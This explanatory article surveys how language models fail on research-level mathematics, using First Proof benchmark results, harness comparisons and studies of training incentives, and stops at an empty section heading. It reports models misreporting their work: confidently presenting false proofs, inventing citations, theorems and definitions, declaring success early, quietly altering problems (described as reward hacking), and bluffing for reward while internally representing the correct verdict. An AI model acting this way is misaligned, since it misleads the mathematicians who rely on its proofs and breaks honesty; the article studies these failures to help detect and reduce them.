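# How language models go wrong on open-ended mathematics: false steps, dead ends and wasted compute

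## Open-ended mathematical tasks and how models attempt them

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write mathematical proofs, and during 2026 some of those proofs settled famous open problems. On many other problems, they confidently present a wrong proof, abandon an approach that would have worked, or cost a lot to run without producing a result. These failures are hardest to spot on open-ended tasks, which ask the model to prove, disprove or explore something, because there is no short answer to check against and sometimes no known solution.

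### Short answers and proofs

Many mathematics benchmarks use questions whose answers a program can check. If the question is how many primes lie below 100, for example, the program compares the reply with 25. In FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, every final answer is an integer or a symbolic expression. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which launched a series of tests of the same name, points out that this format allows automatic grading and also suits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

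A proof that there are infinitely many primes can't be checked against an answer key. Several quite different proofs are correct and many more look correct, so somebody has to read each one. When a task asks only for a number, bad reasoning can produce the right answer without anyone noticing, but in a proof the reasoning is what the task asks for.

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists five ways in which research differs from contests, each of which makes failure more likely or harder to see. A contest has a fixed syllabus, a guaranteed solution to every problem and a large archive of past problems to train on. In research, nobody can guarantee that a solution exists or that known methods will reach it, and the usual axioms neither prove nor refute some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis. Techniques often fail to transfer from one problem to the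 next. Some proofs run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong lemma wastes all the work built on it. Rewards are sparse because it is hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything or whether a long proof is fully correct. The data are also noisy, since published papers contain errors and leave out failed attempts, so a model that learns from them presumably sees very little of mathematicians abandoning bad ideas.

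### From tokens to a proof

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one ("un", "believ" and "able", in Liu's example). Formally, the model is a function $p_\theta: V^{\mathrm{Fin}} \to \Delta(V)$ from finite strings of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary $V$, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$. To write a proof, the software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats with the longer text. A few pages take thousands of draws.

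A reasoning model runs this loop for a long time before it starts writing the proof that the user reads. During that time it may try toy cases, discard ideas and recheck calculations. No part of the loop tests whether a sentence is true. Once the model writes a false lemma, that lemma is part of the input for every later token, and unless the model returns to it, the rest of the proof may be valid reasoning from a false premise.

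Most serious attempts at research problems use an agent, which consists of a model and a *harness*, meaning everything in the agent other than the model. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a literature search or a computation, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. The harness can also keep notes between sessions, run several attempts in parallel, and send a draft back for repair.

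Rethlas, one of several harnesses by Liu and collaborators, has two agents. The first writes a candidate proof as a chain of lemmas ending in the original theorem, word for word. The second is a *verifier*, a model or program that accepts or rejects a proposed proof. It starts with an empty context, sees only the draft and its references, and lists critical errors and gaps. The agents repeat this process until the verifier finds neither. The empty context matters because a model that rereads its own argument catches few of its errors. On one question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, reached a correct one in 44 minutes. One of the system's developers selected this case, so it shows that a harness can succeed where a model alone fails, but not how often this happens.

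Language models also make mistakes when they act as verifiers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, had one version of their harness, Ansatz, review its own intermediate claims, and it accepted 828 of them over ten problems. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of those and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, and the second verifier was also a model, so the rejection rate of about 10% is only a rough guide to the error rate.

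Lean removes that doubt for the part it covers. It is a formal language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof, however long, and rejects the proof if a step is missing. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. When OpenAI released a Lean-certified theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, critics disputed whether the two matched, as Liu records.

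### False steps, dead ends and wasted compute

A *false step* is a claim in a proof that is presented as established but is untrue or unsupported by the argument. One model wrongly assumed that a measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a simpler one, then reasoned correctly from there to a wrong answer. A *dead end* is a line of attack that cannot lead to a solution, or that the model cannot complete. On a question about an inequality between a combined polynomial and the two polynomials used to form it, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro followed a plan that could not have worked because it never used the key quantities of the original two. Both examples come from comments by Abouzaid and colleagues on answers to their own questions. In another of those answers, a false lemma made an unworkable plan look finished, which is one reason the two kinds of failure are hard for a reader to tell apart.

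*Wasted compute* is the tokens, time and money used without producing a usable result. In October 2026, a system built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) cost about $2,000 to run on ten problems and made major errors in every submission, according to First Proof (2026).

### Why long arguments are fragile

Suppose a proof has $n$ steps, each correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole proof is then correct with probability $p^n$. A model that errs on one step in a hundred ($p = 0.99$) would do very well on a school exam, but its probability of getting a 100-step proof right is only 0.37. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to $p = 0.999$, raises that probability to 0.90. For a 1,000-step proof, however, it falls back to 0.37.

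This is a simplified calculation, and real results differ from it in both directions. Errors are not independent, since a model that has misread a definition will make errors throughout one proof and none in the next. When errors cluster like this, more proofs are fully correct than the calculation predicts for the same average accuracy per step. If half of all proofs contain no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step, the average step is still right 99% of the time, but the share of correct hundred-step proofs rises from 0.37 to 0.57.

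Steps also differ in difficulty. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), expert referees who graded AI proofs repeatedly complained that the solutions worked out routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes merely by appealing to "standard arguments". If 99 steps are nearly certain to succeed and the remaining one succeeds three times in ten, the proof succeeds about three times in ten, so the average success rate per step is almost useless for predicting whether the whole proof will succeed.

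A model that finds and repairs nine in ten of its own errors raises its effective per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999. Five independent attempts, each with a 0.37 chance of success, include at least one correct proof 90% of the time. But a person or a verifier still has to pick out a correct proof, and a verifier that passes bad proofs loses much of that gain. The formula may also be too strict, because it counts a proof with one false step as a failure even if the proof needs only a small repair.

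### First Proof

Controlled evidence about research-level proofs is scarce, and the most useful comes from First Proof. The project collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their research but not yet published, so that a model cannot look up the answer.

The first batch, in February 2026, had ten questions from eleven mathematicians. Most were lemmas, small theorems used to prove a larger one, and each had a human proof of roughly five pages or less. The organisers gave them to two public models, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, with a prompt that asked for a rigorous and complete answer and said that one existed. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models could produce confident proofs for all ten, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed,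 and Abouzaid and colleagues traced the main idea of the tenth to an earlier paper. On question 6, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer and offered a correct partial bound; the confident proof of that question came from Gemini.

AI companies did better with systems that the public could not use. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged that at least five of an internal model's ten attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had at first believed a sixth was correct too, but later withdrew that judgment. The results were not the model's work alone, because staff sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies and, for some problems, chose the best of a few attempts. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia worked without human help. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports six solutions (problems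 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) that a majority of expert assessors accepted, though the experts disagreed about problem 8. Aletheia has no released solution for the other four, according to *RMA* (2026), a study of competing research agents. Together the two companies' systems had likely or accepted solutions to eight of the ten problems, but both had them for only three, which suggests that a single score leaves out a good deal about which problems a given system can do.

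According to Harvard FAS, the faculty of one of the organisers, anyone could enter the first batch, nobody enforced rules, and some answers were nearly impossible to vet. The organisers therefore ran everything themselves for the second batch, in June 2026. They tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, from teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA and at Princeton. Each system had one attempt and 24 hours, with no further human input, to solve ten problems whose human proofs ran to at most eight pages. This produced 39 submissions, because a technical fault left one system an answer short. At least two of the thirty referees graded each submission, without knowing which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

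Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. On two more, the best attempt needed major revisions, and on a problem in metric geometry no system made substantial progress. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that seven is the combined total for all four systems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put the best single system at six or seven. Before the test, the authors tried the problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the final ten. The batch therefore leaned towards problems that were hard for the AI of that spring, so the results may well understate how systems would do on a mathematician's everyday lemmas.

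The third batch ran in early October 2026, on problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages. Wrong answers received negative marks, so that a system without a proof would do better to submit nothing. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a submission needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and the models they used.

| System | Models inside | Correct, out of 10 |
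|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra on its own | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems left unanswered |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. The systems in the top three rows all use GPT-6 Astra but score 9, 7 and 4, so a harness can improve a model's results and can apparently also make them worse. Siege got only three problems right, but it submitted just five answers, a much better record than that of Humanize, whose submissions all contained major errors.

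A difference of one or two problems means little. Even if the ten problems were a random sample, which they are not, a score of seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Because the problems and the marking changed between June and October, *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches. The results still show clear improvement. In February the public models proved two short lemmas out of ten problems, and eight months later a single public model, without a third-party harness, proved seven results of up to twelve pages.

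### What models can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. The proof was released as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines. Liu's chronicle of the year also includes several results that would have ranked first in any earlier year. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős on how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, and in July Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

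In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed to an internal model. Within days it had withdrawn three of the results and repaired fourteen. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 count as full solutions and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By that count, the model fully solved around 6% of the problems it tried. That rate is remarkably high for open research problems, but it means the model did not fully solve about 94% of them.

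The number of problems attempted is rarely known. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Their test fixes the list in advance. It consists of 68 of Erdős's problems, all open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each, and accepts only a Lean proof as an answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four systems solved none.

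## Three explanations of the failures

When a model returns a confident wrong proof, it has failed both to find a correct proof and to report that it didn't find one. Researchers explain such failures in three ways: the mathematics may be beyond the model, people may be running a capable model badly, or training may reward giving an answer over admitting ignorance. If the model lacks the ability, users can only wait for a better one. If the set-up is bad, they need a better harness. If training rewards the wrong behaviour, it is mostly up to developers to fix it.

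### Ability

The main argument for the ability explanation is how quickly the failures have receded. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put the models of the time at "about the level of a contest problem". *The Month AI Conquered Math*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the remark and says it was obsolete by May. After the first batch of First Proof, Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that capabilities had been "improving really rapidly". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) likens the Olympiad results of 2025 to AI starting an ambitious college mathematics programme, and First Proof to finishing graduate school. If ability is the limit, a false step marks where the mathematics became too hard for the model, and a later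 model will get past it. But Litt began the January remark by allowing that "with some work" people could probably get more out of the same models, so he was not offering ability as a complete explanation.

Lack of ability also appears among the causes of error listed by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the main source of the incentive argument. Their example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably got 1. They conclude that R1 is probably the better model for the task. (The prompt given to V3 asked for the number with no commentary, which left no room to spell anything out, so one could also blame the set-up.)

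Some limits will remain however good the models get. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never state a falsehood. So a limit on ability guarantees that a model will sometimes lack an answer, but it doesn't force the model to invent one. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of their paper, adds that a weak model may recognise its limits more easily. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

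This reply is weaker in mathematics, because noticing a gap in a proof also takes mathematical ability. A model may present a false lemma as established simply because it can't tell that the lemma is false.

### Set-up

Sometimes, however, the model can find the errors but hasn't been asked to check for them. *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, by Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, describes the team's attempt at the first batch of First Proof problems. Their models were "willing to declare victory early", but when asked for an audit with "ruthless rigor", the same models could find bugs in proofs of problems they could not solve.

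The team therefore worked in a loop. When the model got stuck, they prompted it to plan several routes for separate agents to explore. When it produced a claimed proof, they had one model rewrite every statement and inference, and another audit the rewrite. The loop produced candidate solutions to problems 3 and 10, both still under audit when they wrote. Neither OpenAI's internal model nor Google DeepMind's Aletheia had a likely solution to problem 3, so a correct proof would be a striking result. Armstrong and colleagues call it "short-sighted" to conclude from one failed prompt that AI can't do research mathematics.

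An, Ye and colleagues (2026) make the same case in more detail in *QED*. They trace seven kinds of failure to what they call naive deployment, meaning a single prompt, unchecked output and no structured verification. Their harness, also called QED, includes a countermeasure for each kind of failure. One, also used in Rethlas, is a verifier that starts with an empty context.

The most direct evidence comes from pairs of runs with the same model. Liu reports one pair on whether all zeros are real for a polynomial attached to a matroid, a combinatorial structure that generalises linear independence. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the strongest mode of its web interface, did not finish after two prompts. The same model inside Rethlas found a counterexample in just under five hours. In another case, three mathematicians guided GPT-6 Astra Pro through many rounds on a question in algebraic geometry without solving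 it. Pharos, a later harness by Liu's collaborators that runs several workers in parallel, used GPT-6 Astra to solve the problem in just under 20 hours without human help.

The runs in these comparisons differ in more than the set-up. Several agents working for hours use far more compute than a session in a chat window, and the developers of the harnesses chose which cases to report. The third batch of First Proof has a similar problem. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra's, with a single call per problem, cost $36 and produced only two fewer correct proofs. *From Solvers to Research* warns that the two runs also differed in models and tools, so the gap does not measure what a harness adds. Liu would not object to the higher cost, since one of the design principles in the notes is that "compute can buy intelligence". But only a comparison at equal cost could show that the organisation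 of the work matters, and not just the amount.

The line between model and harness is also blurred. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is several models combined in an opaque framework, so a test of that model "alone" includes a good deal of set-up. Parts of a harness also become unnecessary as models improve. When the developers rebuilt their harness Danus as Pharos for GPT-6 Astra, they removed the outside model that Danus had used for advice, and they gave each worker tasks of one to two hours instead of about ten minutes. Liu expects parts that compensate for a weak model to keep disappearing, but thinks some harness will be needed whenever a task involves more text than a model can take in at once.

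Advocates of better set-ups also accept that the set-up does not explain every failure. QED solved 5 of 18 research projects, and An and colleagues describe many of the rest as longstanding open problems that experts consider difficult.

### Incentive

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) observes that in the first batch of First Proof, "the models didn't say they didn't know". This is a fair description, apart from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's admission on question 6, and neither ability nor set-up obviously explains it. Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that models behave this way because training and testing reward it.

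Their account starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that some false output would follow even if that text contained no errors. The proof compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid, given an even mix of the two. If $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of a model's output that is false, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that it would sort wrongly, then

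$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both corrections are small if there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model is well calibrated, as pretrained models tend to be. Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest to tell from errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The number of a theorem in a rarely cited paper presumably follows no pattern either.

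Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't, because developers optimise their models for benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way, including both devoted to mathematics. This explanation holds only if developers train their models to score well on these benchmarks or use rewards that follow the same scoring rule, since benchmarks don't train models directly. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often uses such rewards.

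### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, then answering scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

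$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip) and 0.9 means 9.

On a 100-problem test, a model might have a 95% chance of solving each of 40 problems and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 60. Under exam scoring, its expected score is 44 points if it answers everything and 38 if it abstains on the hard problems. With a threshold of 0.75, which deducts three points for each wrong answer, its expected score is −124 if it answers everything and 32 if it abstains.

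OpenAI's summary compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy, but a penalty of a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the order. The two models are about equally accurate, so accuracy alone can't explain why the newer one abstains so much more often. OpenAI attributes the older model's errors to strategic guessing but does not say what change in training made the difference.

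### From short answers to proofs

Nobody writes a correct five-page proof by luck, so on a problem far beyond the model, the probability $p$ that its proof is correct is close to zero. With a perfect grader, bluffing would then score hardly higher than admitting failure. For proofs, the incentive argument therefore depends mostly on the grader's mistakes.

Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and also accepts a false one with probability $f$. A submission then passes with probability

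$$q = p + (1-p)f .$$

If $p$ is 0.01 and $f$ is 0.1, about 11% of submissions pass, and about ten in eleven of those that pass are false. A model trained on such verdicts would learn mainly from false proofs that passed. It could also raise its score by making false proofs more convincing, which on a hard problem may be much easier than finding a true one.

A bad grader weakens the penalty as well. If a rejected proof costs $t/(1-t)$, submitting one pays whenever $q > t$, or equivalently whenever

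$$p > \frac{t-f}{1-f}.$$

With a threshold of 0.75, a grader that passes 30% of false proofs lowers the effective threshold to 0.64. If it passes 80% of them, a model would gain by submitting even a proof that was certainly wrong. A formal checker such as Lean brings $f$ close to zero, so training on its results should greatly reduce a model's incentive to submit proofs that are probably wrong.

This extension is conjecture as an account of today's models. Kalai and colleagues note that language models that grade benchmarks may sometimes mark an incorrect bluff as correct, and they count a long response as an error if it contains a single falsehood, but their examples are mostly short factual questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, that reward models learn this preference, and that using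 another language model as the judge makes this worse. Neither work measures $f$ in the training of a frontier model or shows that such a model learned to bluff in proofs because of it.

### Tests of the incentive argument

The closest experiment to the case of proofs used small models. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models of up to about four billion parameters on tasks where one verdict earns a reward $b$ without any check, and the other earns $r$ only if a checker accepts the evidence for it. For example, a model asked whether a program has a bug can answer that the program is correct, which no set of tests can confirm. Or it can answer that the program is buggy and supply an input that makes the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, it should remain honest when $pr > b$.

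It did. In all seven conditions, no run above that line ended in near-constant bluffing. In six of the seven, there were reward levels below the line at which every run collapsed. Some runs just below the line survived because training improved the model's honest attempts before bluffs crowded them out. In one group of logic puzzles, the researchers could still read the correct verdict from the internal activity of a model that had collapsed into bluffing. This is good evidence that, at least in this case, lack of ability doesn't fully explain the failure, since the model still represented the correct verdict but gave the answer that earned the reward.

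Rewards for admitting ignorance can also be too large. One of the seven conditions used school mathematics and rewarded a model for saying "I don't know". The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, but with a high enough reward it said "I don't know" on at least four problems in five. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

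*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a different design as a baseline for mathematical problems, one that doesn't require choosing a reward for abstention. The model states a confidence $q$ with each answer and receives a reward of $1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore rises from zero at no confidence to one point at full confidence. The model's expected reward is highest when $q$ equals its true chance of being right.

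Stating a scoring rule in the prompt, without training the model on it, has worked less well. Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested 12 versions of open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstention. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, they barely took the threshold into account.

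According to Moon, a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering. These results are evidence against a simple remedy more than against the incentive explanation, which concerns the rewards used in training. The jump from 20% to 91% also supports the set-up explanation, because one line of instructions changed the models' behaviour far more than the stakes did.

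*Abstain-R1* (2026) contrasts Kalai and colleagues' account, which blames scoring, with one by Guo and Li, who attribute persistent overconfident errors to "space-optimal" pressures, roughly the limits on what a model can store. If Guo and Li are right, better scoring would leave some of the errors in place. *Abstain-R1* also cites a finding closer to mathematics, by Song and colleagues, that when a question leaves out a necessary condition, models trained by reinforcement learning may invent one and answer with high confidence.

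First Proof's third batch applied something like Kalai and colleagues' rule to research problems by giving negative marks for wrong proofs. Blanks and admitted partial results scored 0, so if a wrong proof loses a full point and a correct one earns a full point, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above one half. Siege's five blanks are consistent with that rule, but Humanize submitted wrong proofs under it. The two systems used different models and harnesses, so this comparison can't show whether Siege left blanks because of Claude's training or the instructions it was given.

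### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different predictions about what should happen when something changes. The predictions below are inferences from each explanation taken on its own, and its advocates did not set them out in this form.

| What changes | Ability | Set-up | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | Failures move to harder problems | Single prompts still fail on long problems | Fewer failures, but the model admits no larger share of them unless its training changes |
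| A better harness | Little gain on problems beyond the model's reach | The same model solves many more problems at equal cost | Fewer false proofs only if the checker catches bluffs |
| Extra compute | Gains soon level off | Gains continue if the compute pays for separate attempts and checks | Wrong proofs may become more persuasive |
| Hints | A missing mathematical idea helps, and "check your work" does not | Advice on how to work helps without any new mathematics | Permission to give up reduces false proofs, and pressure for an answer adds to them |
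| A chance to abstain | The model uses it well only if it can recognise a bad proof | Abstention rises when a separate checker rejects drafts | Abstention follows the rewards used in training |

Some results fit more than one explanation. Pharos took almost 20 hours to solve an algebraic geometry problem without hints, and under 12 hours when experts gave it hints at the start. This fits the view that models are short of ideas, but Pharos found the proof both times, which suggests that the hints saved time rather than supplying a missing ability. The comparison also rests on only one run of each kind.

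All three explanations can be partly true, even of the same proof. Suppose a model lacks the idea for one lemma, writes "clearly" where the argument should be, and gives the proof to a user without a second check. A more able model would have proved the lemma, a separate checker might have caught the gap, and a model with different training might have reported it. An and colleagues draw on two of the explanations. They describe quietly altering the problem as reward hacking, which attributes the failure to incentives, but their countermeasure is a harness that compares the altered statement with the original word by word.

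To separate the causes, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed. Anyone who can pay for the runs can test one model in two harnesses at equal cost, or successive models in the same harness. Testing the incentive explanation requires training the same model under different rewards. The experiments described above that did this directly used far smaller models than those now proving research theorems.

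## False steps stated with confidence

Language models state false claims as confidently as true ones, so a finished proof gives little sign of how likely it is to be right, and the reader has to find the errors. The models of late 2026 prove far more research lemmas than those of February, but some of their proofs are still wrong. Checking their work will get easier if better models simply make fewer false steps, but if the remaining ones are also subtler, each proof may become harder to check even as more proofs are correct.

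Most of the documented false steps take one of four forms. A *fabricated citation* refers to a source that does not exist or does not contain what the model attributes to it. An *unsupported premise* is a claim that the proof depends on and that the model presents as known, without a proof or citation. In the third form, the model applies a real theorem where its conditions do not hold. In the fourth, it carries out a series of local steps without showing that they fit together.

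### A false premise with sound reasoning after it

Martin Hairer's question in the first batch of First Proof concerns the $\Phi^4_3$ measure from quantum field theory. This measure is a probability distribution over fields, which assign values throughout a region of three-dimensional space. Adding the same smooth function $\psi$ to every field gives a shifted distribution. Hairer asked whether the original and shifted distributions are *equivalent*, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both.

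Suppose one machine generates a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and another can generate any number in that range but generates those near 1 more often. Their distributions are equivalent, so no single draw can prove which machine produced it. If the second machine instead generates numbers between 2 and 3, one draw is enough to tell them apart. The two distributions are then *mutually singular*, meaning that some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other.

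Write $\mu$ for the $\Phi^4_3$ measure, $T$ for the shift, and $\nu$ for the *free field* measure, a simpler distribution for fields that do not interact. In outline, the wrong proof goes

$$\mu \sim \nu, \qquad \nu \sim T\nu, \qquad T\nu \sim T\mu, \qquad \text{so} \quad \mu \sim T\mu,$$

where $\sim$ means "is equivalent to". The second link is a standard theorem about Gaussian distributions, of which $\nu$ is one. The third comes from applying the shift to both sides of the first. The conclusion follows from the three links, so a reader who only checks whether each line follows from the ones before will find nothing wrong.

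The first link, however, is false. In two dimensions $\mu$ and $\nu$ are equivalent and the same argument would be correct, but in three dimensions they are mutually singular. Hairer describes this error in the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published on their February tests. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Arnesh Banerjee and Ayushi Bhattacharjee report the same premise from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its answer presented the premise as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and gave no proof or citation.

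The premise is also stronger than the property in question, since if $\mu$ were equivalent to the free field, it would also be equivalent to its own shifts. Hairer explains that, if the dimension is allowed to vary, equivalence with the free field fails at 8/3, while the borderline for equivalence under shifts is exactly 3. The hard part is deciding which side of that borderline three dimensions fall on, and starting from the false premise skips that step.

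Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that the original and shifted distributions are mutually singular whenever $\psi$ is not zero everywhere. Their proof uses a test to distinguish the two. The test keeps only the waves in the field up to a frequency $N$, computes a corrected version of the field's cube, averages this against $\psi$, and divides by a suitable power of $\log N$. For fields from the original distribution, the result tends to zero as $N$ grows. Adding $\psi$ to the field adds a term that grows at least as fast as $\log N$, so it still grows after the division.

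### Citations that do not hold up

A fabricated citation should be easier to catch than an unsupported premise if someone checks the source, because an unsupported premise gives the reader nothing to look up.

Andrew Blumberg's question in the first batch came from a branch of topology that studies spaces with symmetries. Several runs cited nonexistent lemmas from a real work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one credited a result to a paper that does not exist. On Hairer's question, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro made a less blatant error of the same kind. It quoted a relevant note from Hairer's homepage but claimed that it contained a detailed proof, when it held only a very short sketch.

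In the second batch, Larry Guth's problem was to find limits on the ways in which one four-dimensional box can map onto another without enlarging the area of any surface inside it. The prompt called for "complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer, submission 4C, deduced the result from a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem, which it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed this, according to Abouzaid and colleagues.

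Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov considered several coins that each land heads with probability $p$ and have weights adding up to 1. They asked for which $p$ the total weight of the heads is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$, whatever the weights. With three equal weights and $p = 0.4$, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads. This happens with probability 0.352, so the condition fails for $p = 0.4$. It may hold for every $p$ up to 1/3, but their argument covers only $p \le 10^{-46}$, and they suspect that the full range would be very hard to prove.

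ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (submission 3C) claimed the full range. Its proof rests on two lemmas, one comparing unequal weights with equal ones and one for equal weights, but neither appears in the sources it cited. The comparison lemma is a slightly stronger form of Csóka's conjecture, which was open at the time. A UCLA harness built on the same model (submission 3B) relied on a similar pair of lemmas, which were also missing from the cited works, and the referees gave an explicit counterexample to its comparison lemma. Both submissions used the bad citations in place of a proof of the unsolved part of the problem.

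A model can also make up a definition. Momus, a harness from Princeton that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to show that certain algebras are "properly proximal". In submission 10D it invented a meaning for the term and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept for algebras that general. One referee judged the argument unrelated to the problem.

Abouzaid and colleagues list the citation faults that referees flagged in each submission. Added up by system, they come to the following.

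| System | Submissions | Relevant work left out | Wrong citation | Both faults | No fault flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| UCLA harness | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Momus | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 39 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Referees flagged 23 of the 39 submissions. The count should be at least 24, because 4C contains an invented theorem but is not marked in the list. Momus had the fewest faults, possibly in part because it cited little. One of its answers cited only one paper, and it was the wrong one.

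Eight of the eleven submissions that only left out relevant work received a passing grade, compared with three of the twelve that contained a wrong citation. Bad citations alone can't explain the gap, because the organisers told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible solution over its references. A wrong citation more often took the place of a missing proof, whereas an argument can be right even if the model doesn't credit its source. Three systems, for example, solved Richard Schwartz's problem by adapting a proof he had already published, in two cases down to the labels B, T, D and H, and none of them properly credited it.

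### Real theorems outside their conditions

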